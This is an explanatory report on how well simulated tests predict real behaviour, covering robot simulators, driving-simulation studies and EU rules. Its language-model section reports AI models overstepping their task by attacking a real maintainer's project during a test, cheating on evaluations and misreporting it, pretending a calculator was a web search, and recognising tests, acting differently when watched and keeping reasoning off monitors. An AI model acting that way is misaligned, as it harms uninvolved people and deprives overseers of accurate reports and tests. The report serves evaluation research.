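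*A Practical Recipe* compares three simulated benchmarks, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, with a physical robot arm. Five policies attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up or opening objects, under four kinds of disturbance. The researchers changed the appearance of the scene ("vision"), the position of the objects ("layout"), the wording of the instruction ("language") or the object to be handled ("behaviour"). They made 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The table shows the rank correlation between the five policies' order in simulation and their order on the physical arm.

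| Disturbance | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Language | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Behaviour | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

The three simulators gave different results, as driving simulators have when testers ran the same driver-assistance system in each. VLA-Arena matched the real ranking exactly when instructions changed, but its ranking when appearance changed had no relation to the real one. A developer who saw only the average could not tell which of its rankings to trust.

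With only five policies, each of these correlations is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real one, so a random order would match or beat REALM's average about 12% of the time. Agreement under four disturbances is more convincing than agreement under one, but the policies were the same each time, and one of them, π0.5, came first or second in every real ranking. Using REALM's order for changed layouts for all four disturbances would have given an average correlation of 0.825, higher than the 0.700 from its four separate orders. REALM's rankings may therefore reflect which policies were generally good, but not how their order depends on the disturbance.

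The order of the policies in the physical runs is uncertain too. Each policy had five physical runs per task and disturbance, or 45 per disturbance across all nine tasks. With 45 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points. For changed layouts, REALM's ranking differed from the physical one only by swapping two neighbouring policies, and the MMRV of 0.008 implies that their real success rates differed by about 2 points. That is roughly one run in 45, so a different result in a single run could have raised the correlation from 0.9 to 1.0.

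The researchers also considered whether the simulators differed because some matched the real tasks more closely than others. In REALM, they replaced the banana in one task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog. The success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. They conclude that the simulator's fidelity matters more than the choice of object. However, they checked only one task in one simulator and did not vary its fidelity.

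### Which disturbances do the most harm?

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still mislead a developer about what to fix. If a physical robot often fails when someone moves the cup, but in simulation it fails mostly when the instruction is reworded, the developer will collect the wrong training data. The researchers therefore compared *failure profiles*, which show how much each disturbance harms a policy relative to the others.

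For a policy with success rate S under some disturbance, the profile value is

(highest S − this S) / (highest S − lowest S),

where the highest and lowest rates are taken over all the disturbances. The least harmful disturbance gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. The table shows the averages over the five policies.

| Disturbance | Physical robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
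| Vision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Language | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested |

On the physical robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changed layouts, changed instructions and changed appearance. REALM, which also had the best average rank correlation, was the only simulator to reproduce this order. VLA-Arena made changed layouts look like the main problem and unfamiliar objects fairly easy.

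This test lies between matching scores and matching evidence. A map of decisive evidence estimates which changes to an input would matter, while a failure profile records what happens when a tester makes such changes. The profile needs no explanation method, so disagreements between heatmaps don't affect it. Two simulators with the same overall success rate can have different profiles if the policy depends on colour in one and position in the other.

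But a profile is much coarser than an evidence map. It treats everything visual as one factor and averages over many runs. A policy might fail under changed lighting because it can't detect the cup in reality and can't detect its own gripper in the simulator, and the two profiles would still agree. The scaling also removes the absolute size of the drop in success rate. Suppose the four success rates are 70%, 50%, 60% and 30% on the robot, and 90%, 80%, 85% and 70% in the simulator. Both profiles are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, although the most harmful disturbance lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points in reality and only 20 in the simulator.

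The disturbances were not fully comparable either. The researchers used similar changes of appearance, layout and wording in all the simulators, but kept each simulator's own selection of unfamiliar objects, so the objects in VLA-Arena may have been easier. The link between good rankings and realistic profiles also rests on only three simulators, one of which lacked one of the disturbances. The profile is still a valuable addition for testers, because it can reveal when a simulator produces the right ranking for the wrong reasons.

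### Fine-tuning changes the system

Policies trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because it looks unfamiliar. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the five policies on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM and compared the new simulated results with the real ones. The average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the failure profiles fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

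Fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations per task gave the best results. With 20, the failure profiles matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun memorising the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction. They chose 10 after seeing how well each amount agreed with the physical results, so the improvement might be smaller for new policies.

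This adaptation may be acceptable for a developer who wants to rank training methods. It is a problem for someone testing a fixed system because, as with object detectors retrained on rendered images, the policy in the simulator is no longer the one that will control the robot. Fine-tuning may remove a weakness that the original policy still has, or add a new one. On some tasks, such as stacking a cube, certain policies succeeded less often after fine-tuning. A tester who fine-tunes should treat the adapted policy as part of the test method and check its predictions against physical runs of the original.

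*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for teaching robots from videos of people. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.89, but the policies in the simulator had learned from simulated robot demonstrations and those on the physical robot from real ones. The result supports using the simulator to choose a method, but it isn't direct evidence of how a single trained policy would behave in both settings.

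### Simulators learned from video

Some newer simulators, called *learned world simulators*, use a video model instead of a physics engine. The model takes the current camera image and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to the last of these images, and the cycle repeats. Because the model learns from recordings, it can imitate things that are hard to program, such as soft tissue. But its mistakes become part of the next input, so they can build up as steering errors do.

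Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, tested such a model for a surgical robot. They used three policies, each halfway through training and at the end, on four suturing tasks with ten physical runs each. Every simulated run started from the first image of a physical run. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.72 across the 24 combinations of policy, training stage and task. For single tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.47 for handing over a needle to 0.84 for tying a knot.

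The simulated success rates were too high by 14 percentage points on average. In some generated videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. The opposite also happened, with needles falling out of a perfect grip, but less often. An earlier version of the simulator had learned only from successful operations and was much more optimistic:

| Recordings used to train the simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV | Excess in success rate |
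|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 0.71 | 0.13 | 14.0 points |
| Successes only | 0.62 | 0.15 | 32.5 points |

Adding failures more than halved the excess but hardly changed the MMRV. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have judged the two versions almost equally good, although one was badly wrong about how often the robot succeeds.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report the closest agreement so far. They ran eight general-purpose policies in a video model, starting from images recorded in RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on physical robots. The results of 4,186 generated runs had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. They had trained the model on its own slightly imperfect output as well as on real recordings to limit the build-up of errors. The agreement improved with the number of runs.

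These scores measure progress on the task rather than success rates. Another AI model watched each video and gave it 0 to 5 points, so that a policy could get credit for picking up an object even if a video error then made the object vanish. This is fairer to the policy than counting a failure, but it doesn't show whether the policy would have finished the task. The scores can be used to rank policies, but they are a poor guide to how often a physical robot would fail.

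Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found strong correlations between simulated and physical results on four tasks. Like the surgical simulator, theirs inflated scores, but only slightly and on three of the tasks. They argue that this does not matter for choosing between policies if one is much better than the other. It does matter for safety, because too many simulated successes create false confidence.

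### High correlations and wrong choices

Simulators with physics engines can reach similar correlations when they copy a real scene closely. *SimFoundry*, by Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), reconstructs a scene from a single video. Across seven tasks, its results had an average correlation of 0.911 with physical results. When the team ran the same policies in PolaRiS, another simulator built from real scenes, the average was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better when the policies are first lightly fine-tuned on its data, but the team skipped this step to test the policies unchanged. Reconstructing a real scene evidently does not guarantee that simulated results will agree with physical ones.

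Three of the seven tasks had only three policies each. Under the usual statistical assumptions, three pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. An average over several tasks is more reliable, but the individual correlations can easily be due to chance.

Another problem is that combining easy and hard conditions can produce a high correlation even when the simulator ranks policies wrongly. Suppose policy X succeeds in 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones in physical runs, and policy Y in 70% and 20%. In simulation, X succeeds in 70% and 20%, and Y in 80% and 30%. The simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order in both conditions, but the correlation across the four pairs of numbers is 0.92 because both policies do better on easy tasks in simulation and in reality.

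*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and physical results across four policies and four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes to new scenes with new objects. Part of this correlation may arise because the same levels are hard in both simulation and physical runs. The correlation in *H2RBench* likewise combines four methods with four tasks, and every method did much worse at inserting a ring onto a peg than at putting a mug on a plate. To support a choice between policies, researchers need to calculate the correlation within each task or level, as Zbinden and colleagues did alongside their combined figure.

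### What a correct ranking leaves open

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be wrong about all of their failure rates. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real runs, and in 99%, 98% and 97% of simulated ones, the correlation and the rank correlation are both 1 and the MMRV is 0. But the simulated failure rates are a tenth of the real ones. A tester who accepts any policy that fails in less than 5% of simulated runs would approve all three, though none meets that limit in real runs. The tester could correct the average statistically with some paired physical runs, but the ranking alone is not enough to do this.

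A ranking also doesn't show which runs fail. In a small experiment on pig tissue, Zbinden and colleagues recorded seven successes in nine physical attempts and eight in nine simulated ones. The totals are close, but a run that succeeded in simulation could still have failed physically. Each simulated run begins with an image from a physical one, so a tester could count such cases to estimate the false clearance risk.

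Even the ranking is established only for policies like those compared. A developer who tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best simulated score will tend to pick one that benefits from the simulator's mistakes. The selected version therefore needs its own physical runs.

Systems that differ a lot are also easier to rank. In *H2RBench*, simulated success rates ranged from 0% to 82%, so a simulator could be off by several percentage points and still get most of the order right. But two releases of a driving system might both complete more than 99.99% of their trips. Errors of the size found in these robot simulators would then be hundreds of times larger than the difference the tester is trying to detect.

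## Language models tested on invented scenarios and simulated users

A conversation is easier to imitate than a robot's grip because a test can use the same kind of text that a language model receives in real use. Testers write requests by hand, have another language model invent them, or pick difficult ones from real conversations. They may add simulated files, emails or results from tools the model can operate, such as a web browser. They then count how often the model does something it should not, such as deceiving the user.

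The three criteria also apply to text. Input fidelity is high if test conversations are hard to tell from real ones. Output fidelity is high if the model behaves the same way in both, which testers usually check by comparing how often a behaviour occurs. The decisive evidence matches if the same facts, such as the user's instructions or the harm an action would do, determine the model's behaviour in both.

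A language model can infer from an artefact in synthetic text that it is being tested, work out what the test is for, and act accordingly. Signs of testing can then determine its behaviour, even though such signs are rare in real use. A steering network may also react to a rendering artefact, but it cannot infer anything from it.

### Telling tests from real use

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). One way to measure this is to give a separate copy of a model a complete transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 in an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The model classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as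 tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests covered coding, mathematics and dishonest behaviour, and some had never been public. Their format usually revealed that they were tests, for example through an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it classified a conversation as a test would also do so in about one in 19 real conversations.

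Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures its ability to tell, but doesn't show whether it considers the question while working on a task. To check this, Williams and colleagues searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. They also counted *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. For example, a model might consider how a grader would score its answer without concluding that it is in a test. Metagaming occurred in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

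Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Better tests can be much harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones. But this kind of input fidelity depends on which model reads the input. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that one generation of models may easily identify an environment that seemed realistic to the previous generation. Testers therefore have to measure realism again for each new model. Anthropic also considers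 it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most signs of a test by starting from real conversations. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is in use, they apply the same check to its real conversations.

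The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, just as combining easy and hard tasks can produce high correlations for robot simulators.

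A harder test is whether the new method forecasts better than simple alternatives. One extrapolates from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Another assumes that each rate stays the same as the previous model's. The table shows how often the new method gave the better forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Better than challenging prompts | Better than assuming no change |
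|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Real rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change. They were better where the rates did change, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will. In practice, the method is useful for warning of changes. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time across all the releases. On the kinds of misbehaviour that the challenging prompts cover, the forecast got it right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

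The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate).

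The rates on the right-hand side, except the real one, come from the test set-up. The first factor measures the effect of using conversations from an earlier release, and the second measures the effect of the set-up itself, such as tools that work differently from the real ones. The factors can partly cancel. If old conversations double a rate and the set-up cuts it to a sixth, the forecast is too low by a factor of three. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the set-up, so using real user messages was not enough to make the forecasts accurate. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

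Outside researchers do not have access to such conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still right about which model had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These comparisons are of rates, so they do not show that the same conversations lead to misbehaviour in the test and in use. The automatic checker may also make the same mistakes in both settings. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and access through other companies' software. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also contain few situations that only a new model can get into. During limited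 internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods, OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

### Simulated users and simulated tools

Williams and colleagues stop after one reply, so they never predict what the user would write next. In preliminary experiments they tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. But a test of a booking assistant, for example, has to continue until the customer has a booking or gives up. Testers often use a *simulated user*, which is a second language model with instructions such as "you want to move your flight to Friday". The test is then a closed loop, and a small oddity in the simulated user's replies can lead the conversation somewhere few people would take it.

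A simulated user can be fluent and still make the test too easy. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 95% of conversations in which the customer gives the booking number at once, and in 60% of those in which it has to ask. If 90% of simulated customers and 50% of human ones give the number at once, the assistant succeeds in 91.5% of simulated conversations and 77.5% of real ones. A tester who knows how often each group gives the number at once can correct the score with importance weighting. That correction fails if the simulated customers also answer the assistant's questions more clearly than people do, because the 60% measured in simulation is then too high for human customers. To check for this, the tester has to run the same version of the assistant on the same tasks with human users and compare the results task by task.

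Research on this kind of fidelity has lagged behind the building of test environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the simulated environments in which developers train and test such assistants. It concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that the evaluation of fidelity remains under-researched.

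Simulating tools poses a similar problem. A coding assistant may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model invent the tool results for tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

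The model that judged the continuations was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might be able to tell them apart. OpenAI notes that even when a task comes from real use, inconsistent tool results can reveal that the environment is artificial and change the tested model's behaviour.

### Recognising a test and acting differently

A test can still be valid if the model recognises it as a test, provided that recognition doesn't change the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*. Checking for it requires comparing behaviour with and without recognition, and existing comparisons have given mixed results.

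In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed to the fall. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being tested from the chain of thought and less common when they added them.

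The experiment varied the suspected cue itself, so it is good evidence that such statements affected behaviour in these tests. It does not show how much of the thirtyfold reduction they caused. The edited reasoning is also text the model did not write, and it may have influenced the model in other ways.

A later OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction. It tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Statements that the model was being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

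What a model thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized that it was being tested. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified a test of respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it assumed a test of resisting *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads). The second assumption could give a model a reason to ignore a warning, because it might mistake the warning for a planted instruction.

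These two percentages do not prove that the guess caused the difference, because nobody assigned the guesses at random. A badly worded warning might look like an attack and also be harder to follow. Telling the model the purpose of the test in a randomly chosen half of the cases would separate the two explanations. Hsu and Arnesen also say their matching of test cases to real ones is approximate.

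Models that did better in the test generally also did better in real use, so OpenAI considers the test useful for comparing models. But the gap between test and real-use results differed by up to 27 points between models, more than enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

Anthropic checks a model's internal activations, as well as its writing, for signs that it recognizes a test. An investigator uses tools to read the activations, and a judge rates each test transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the readings connect this recognition to a concrete choice. According to cheema, Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

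This method can detect that the model recognises a test even when the model never writes this down. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge's view that a reading is connected to a choice is also weaker evidence than an intervention, in which developers suppress the activations that represent being tested and run the same scenario again. If misbehaviour becomes more common, recognition was probably reducing it. As with edits to an image, developers would need a control, which here means suppressing unrelated activations to the same degree.

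### Telling the model that the target is real

The most detailed intervention on a scenario's facts followed a real incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had described the people it targeted as simulated. If it attacked because of this mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

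Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and applied up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet access was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

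After about four edits, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and outside its task. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run, so the facts about the target changed its answers but not its actions. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

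The explicit ban stopped most attacks, so the model evidently used the summary, and the edits about the maintainer did not fail merely because it ignored the text. This suggests that the model's belief that the target was simulated, which it gave as a justification, did not determine what it did, whereas an instruction usually could.

Another possible explanation is that the model picked up signs in the tool results, despite the edits, that the replay really was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment for this reason. The edits also came after the model had prepared the attack, and the same information might have had more effect earlier.

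Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The apparent size of this inconsistency depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Two beliefs with opposite effects

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an unauthorised attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for the other four were between 0% and 1%.

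To interpret these figures, they distinguish two beliefs a model may have about its situation. If it concludes that everything around it is simulated, it may attack because nobody can be harmed, and the test will produce false alarms. If it concludes that someone is testing its alignment, it may refrain from an attack it would carry out in real use, and the test will give false confidence.

Both problems affected the results. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

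Even so, they advise testers not to dismiss misbehaviour just because the model assumed it was in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 assumed that real people were simulated. A test in which the model attacks because it considers the target simulated may therefore reproduce what would happen in real use, including the reason the model gives.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Most of these findings rely on the chain of thought, which looks like a direct record of what determined a model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident without it. The experiment that added and removed statements about being tested also shows that this text can affect what a model does next.

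But the text can leave out important information. In the replay, models considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. AISI found something similar when it tested five models for cheating, with 475 runs each. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, and some wrote hardly any reasoning about the step where they did so. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had reasoned about whether an action was cheating and then done it anyway.

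A model can also state a reason that did not affect its decision. When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI too. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. They consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's arguments support what it is already doing. They could not confirm the cause because they lacked information about the model's training.

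Models may also come to need less written reasoning. In its December report, AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing down any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. Such a model could also work out, without writing it down, that it is being tested.

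Models have had difficulty changing their reasoning on purpose. According to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, an OpenAI-led study gave 13 models instructions such as avoiding certain words while reasoning, and they succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggle when the reasoning is tens of thousands of words long. Both studies told the models what to change, so neither shows how often models hide something without instructions.

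A model's written reasoning, like an explanation map of an image, is most useful for suggesting which facts a tester should vary. Facts are easier to vary in text than in photographs. A tester can delete a warning from a real conversation in seconds, let the model reply again, and then make the same change in a synthetic conversation.

The main difficulty is the number of runs needed, since a language model may answer the same message differently each time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change doubles a behaviour from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 430 runs of each version. Calculator hacking was forecast to occur at a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and detecting a doubling from that rate would take about 1.4 million runs of each version.

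## Surveys of research, interviews with engineers and official rules

Lambertenghi and colleagues counted how often automated driving researchers check whether simulated results hold up. In May 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, and found 4,195 publications in English since 2018. They kept the 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or reduce a difference between simulation and reality that matters for testing.

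### What 235 studies measured

Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) propose a way to reduce the gap between simulated tests and reality, and the other 56 only measure it. Almost all (94%) report some kind of validation or measurement, most commonly a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality (132 studies).

What they compare varies more. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the metrics that bear on the gap into four families. A study can use several.

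| Family of metrics | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | image similarity, detection rate | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | speed, path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | acceleration, steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | collisions, time to collision | 34 |

The largest family combines input fidelity, such as the similarity of two images, with output fidelity, such as whether a detector finds the same cars. Only 34 studies (14%) measure a safety outcome, and only eight of those report a pass/fail result or how often the automated system disengaged. Another 89 studies cannot measure output fidelity because they evaluate the simulator or the test equipment and have no driving system under test.

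None of the categories covers the evidence a system relies on, although one of the 235 studies, Lambertenghi and Stocco's comparison of image scores, measured attention. The mapping does note that real and synthetic inputs can look alike but produce different internal representations, and it recommends checking whether such differences affect the system's decisions.

Only 61 studies use metrics from more than one family. Of these, nine use at least three families and three use all four. Even a study that uses several may not connect them. For example, it might report that a new renderer makes better images and that the simulated car drives at realistic speeds, without testing whether the better images changed the driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a flaw in the simulation changes the system's behaviour, which then changes the test verdict. Each link needs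 its own evidence, and their data do not show how many studies provide it.

They call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs to fill this gap, reporting all four combinations of pass and fail. They also want routine scenarios separated from those near the pass threshold. Suppose simulation and reality agree in all of 950 routine scenarios but disagree in 10 of 50 borderline ones. The overall disagreement rate is 1%, but it is 20% in the borderline scenarios, where a small error can change the verdict.

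### Data for building and data for checking

A team can use real data, such as recordings of a street, to build a simulator or to check its accuracy. If it uses the same recordings for both, the check mainly shows how well the simulator reproduces the data it was fitted to. Recordings that the team kept back make a better check, but they still show only what the camera saw on the recorded route. To find out whether a car would drive the same way in the simulator and on the street, the team also has to drive a real car.

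Lambertenghi and colleagues classified the test set-up that each study proposes and the reference it compares the set-up with. They divided both into six components, because a test can put a real car among virtual pedestrians or feed real recordings to a simulated car.

| Component | What it covers | Simulated in the set-up | Real in the reference | Missing from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
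| Scenario | road and weather | 118 | 141 | 53 |
| Actors | other road users | 112 | 112 | 87 |
| Perception | sensors and their data | 93 | 112 | 88 |
| Localisation | estimate of the car's own position | 82 | 67 | 144 |
| Actuation | steering, brakes and motion | 87 | 64 | 147 |
| Control | on-board computer and driving software | 88 | 54 | 152 |

The reference omits actuation and control in more than 60% of studies. A study of camera images does not need them, but it cannot support a conclusion about how a whole car would behave. In 55 studies, the reference has real content for the scene, the sensing and the control of the car. Five of these studies use only recordings, and the other 50 include experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

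These counts describe what researchers published and don't measure the quality of the studies. Three reviewers agreed well when they independently classified ten pilot studies, but they later divided most of the screening, so some borderline decisions may depend on who read the paper. The search also excluded industrial reports, so it may miss much of what companies do to check their own simulators.

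### Nine interviews

For *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, researchers interviewed nine practitioners who test automated driving systems about their work. The participants came from nine companies in six countries, and five had seven or more years of experience with automated driving. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and used nine open questions. The researchers invited participants to correct their transcripts, then grouped similar passages into themes without choosing the themes beforehand.

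The participants judged simulators by the purpose of the test and also distinguished what software can show from what requires hardware. One said that software simulation may be enough for some functions but cannot expose hardware faults or delays, which require tests with the real components or the whole vehicle. Participants considered perception especially hard to simulate, because it depends on light, shadows and how the sensors behave, and its errors can affect everything the car does next.

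One engineer said that a neural network may behave differently after developers convert and compress it for the car's computer. If they test only the original network, they are testing a slightly different system from the one on the road, even if every simulated image is perfect.

Participants decided whether they had tested enough by combining requirements, collision and success rates, scenario coverage, distance driven and comparisons with human drivers. Two said they also relied on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said time and resources limited how much they tested. Participants knew of no established way to decide when a set of scenarios is realistic or complete enough. None of the measures in the study shows what evidence a system used, though two participants said hard-to-interpret models make it harder to argue that a car is safe.

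Interviews like these can show that a practice or problem exists and why engineers work as they do, but not how common the practice or problem is. If one company in ten compared explanation maps of real and simulated images, there would be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that nine randomly chosen companies included none that did. If all nine described the same practice, that would show with 95% confidence only that at least 72% of companies follow it. The actual sample was not random, since the researchers already knew seven of the nine participants or had met them through earlier collaborations.

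Interviews also cannot show whether a practice works. The researchers did not watch any tests or inspect the results, so an engineer's confidence in a simulator is evidence of how the company uses it but not of how accurate it is.

### What the European Union requires

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence, but approval may not rest on it alone. The approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road, as far as they suit the conditions the vehicle is designed for.

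The regulation's rules on the credibility of simulation require the manufacturer to choose metrics and show that simulated and real results agree closely enough for the simulation's intended use. The examples include detection rates, positions, speeds, and the moment when the car starts to brake. Most of these concern what the system does, so they resemble output fidelity. But the manufacturer may validate parts of the simulator separately, such as its model of a camera or radar, which is closer to input fidelity. Under the rules, the exact method depends on how the simulator is built and what it is for.

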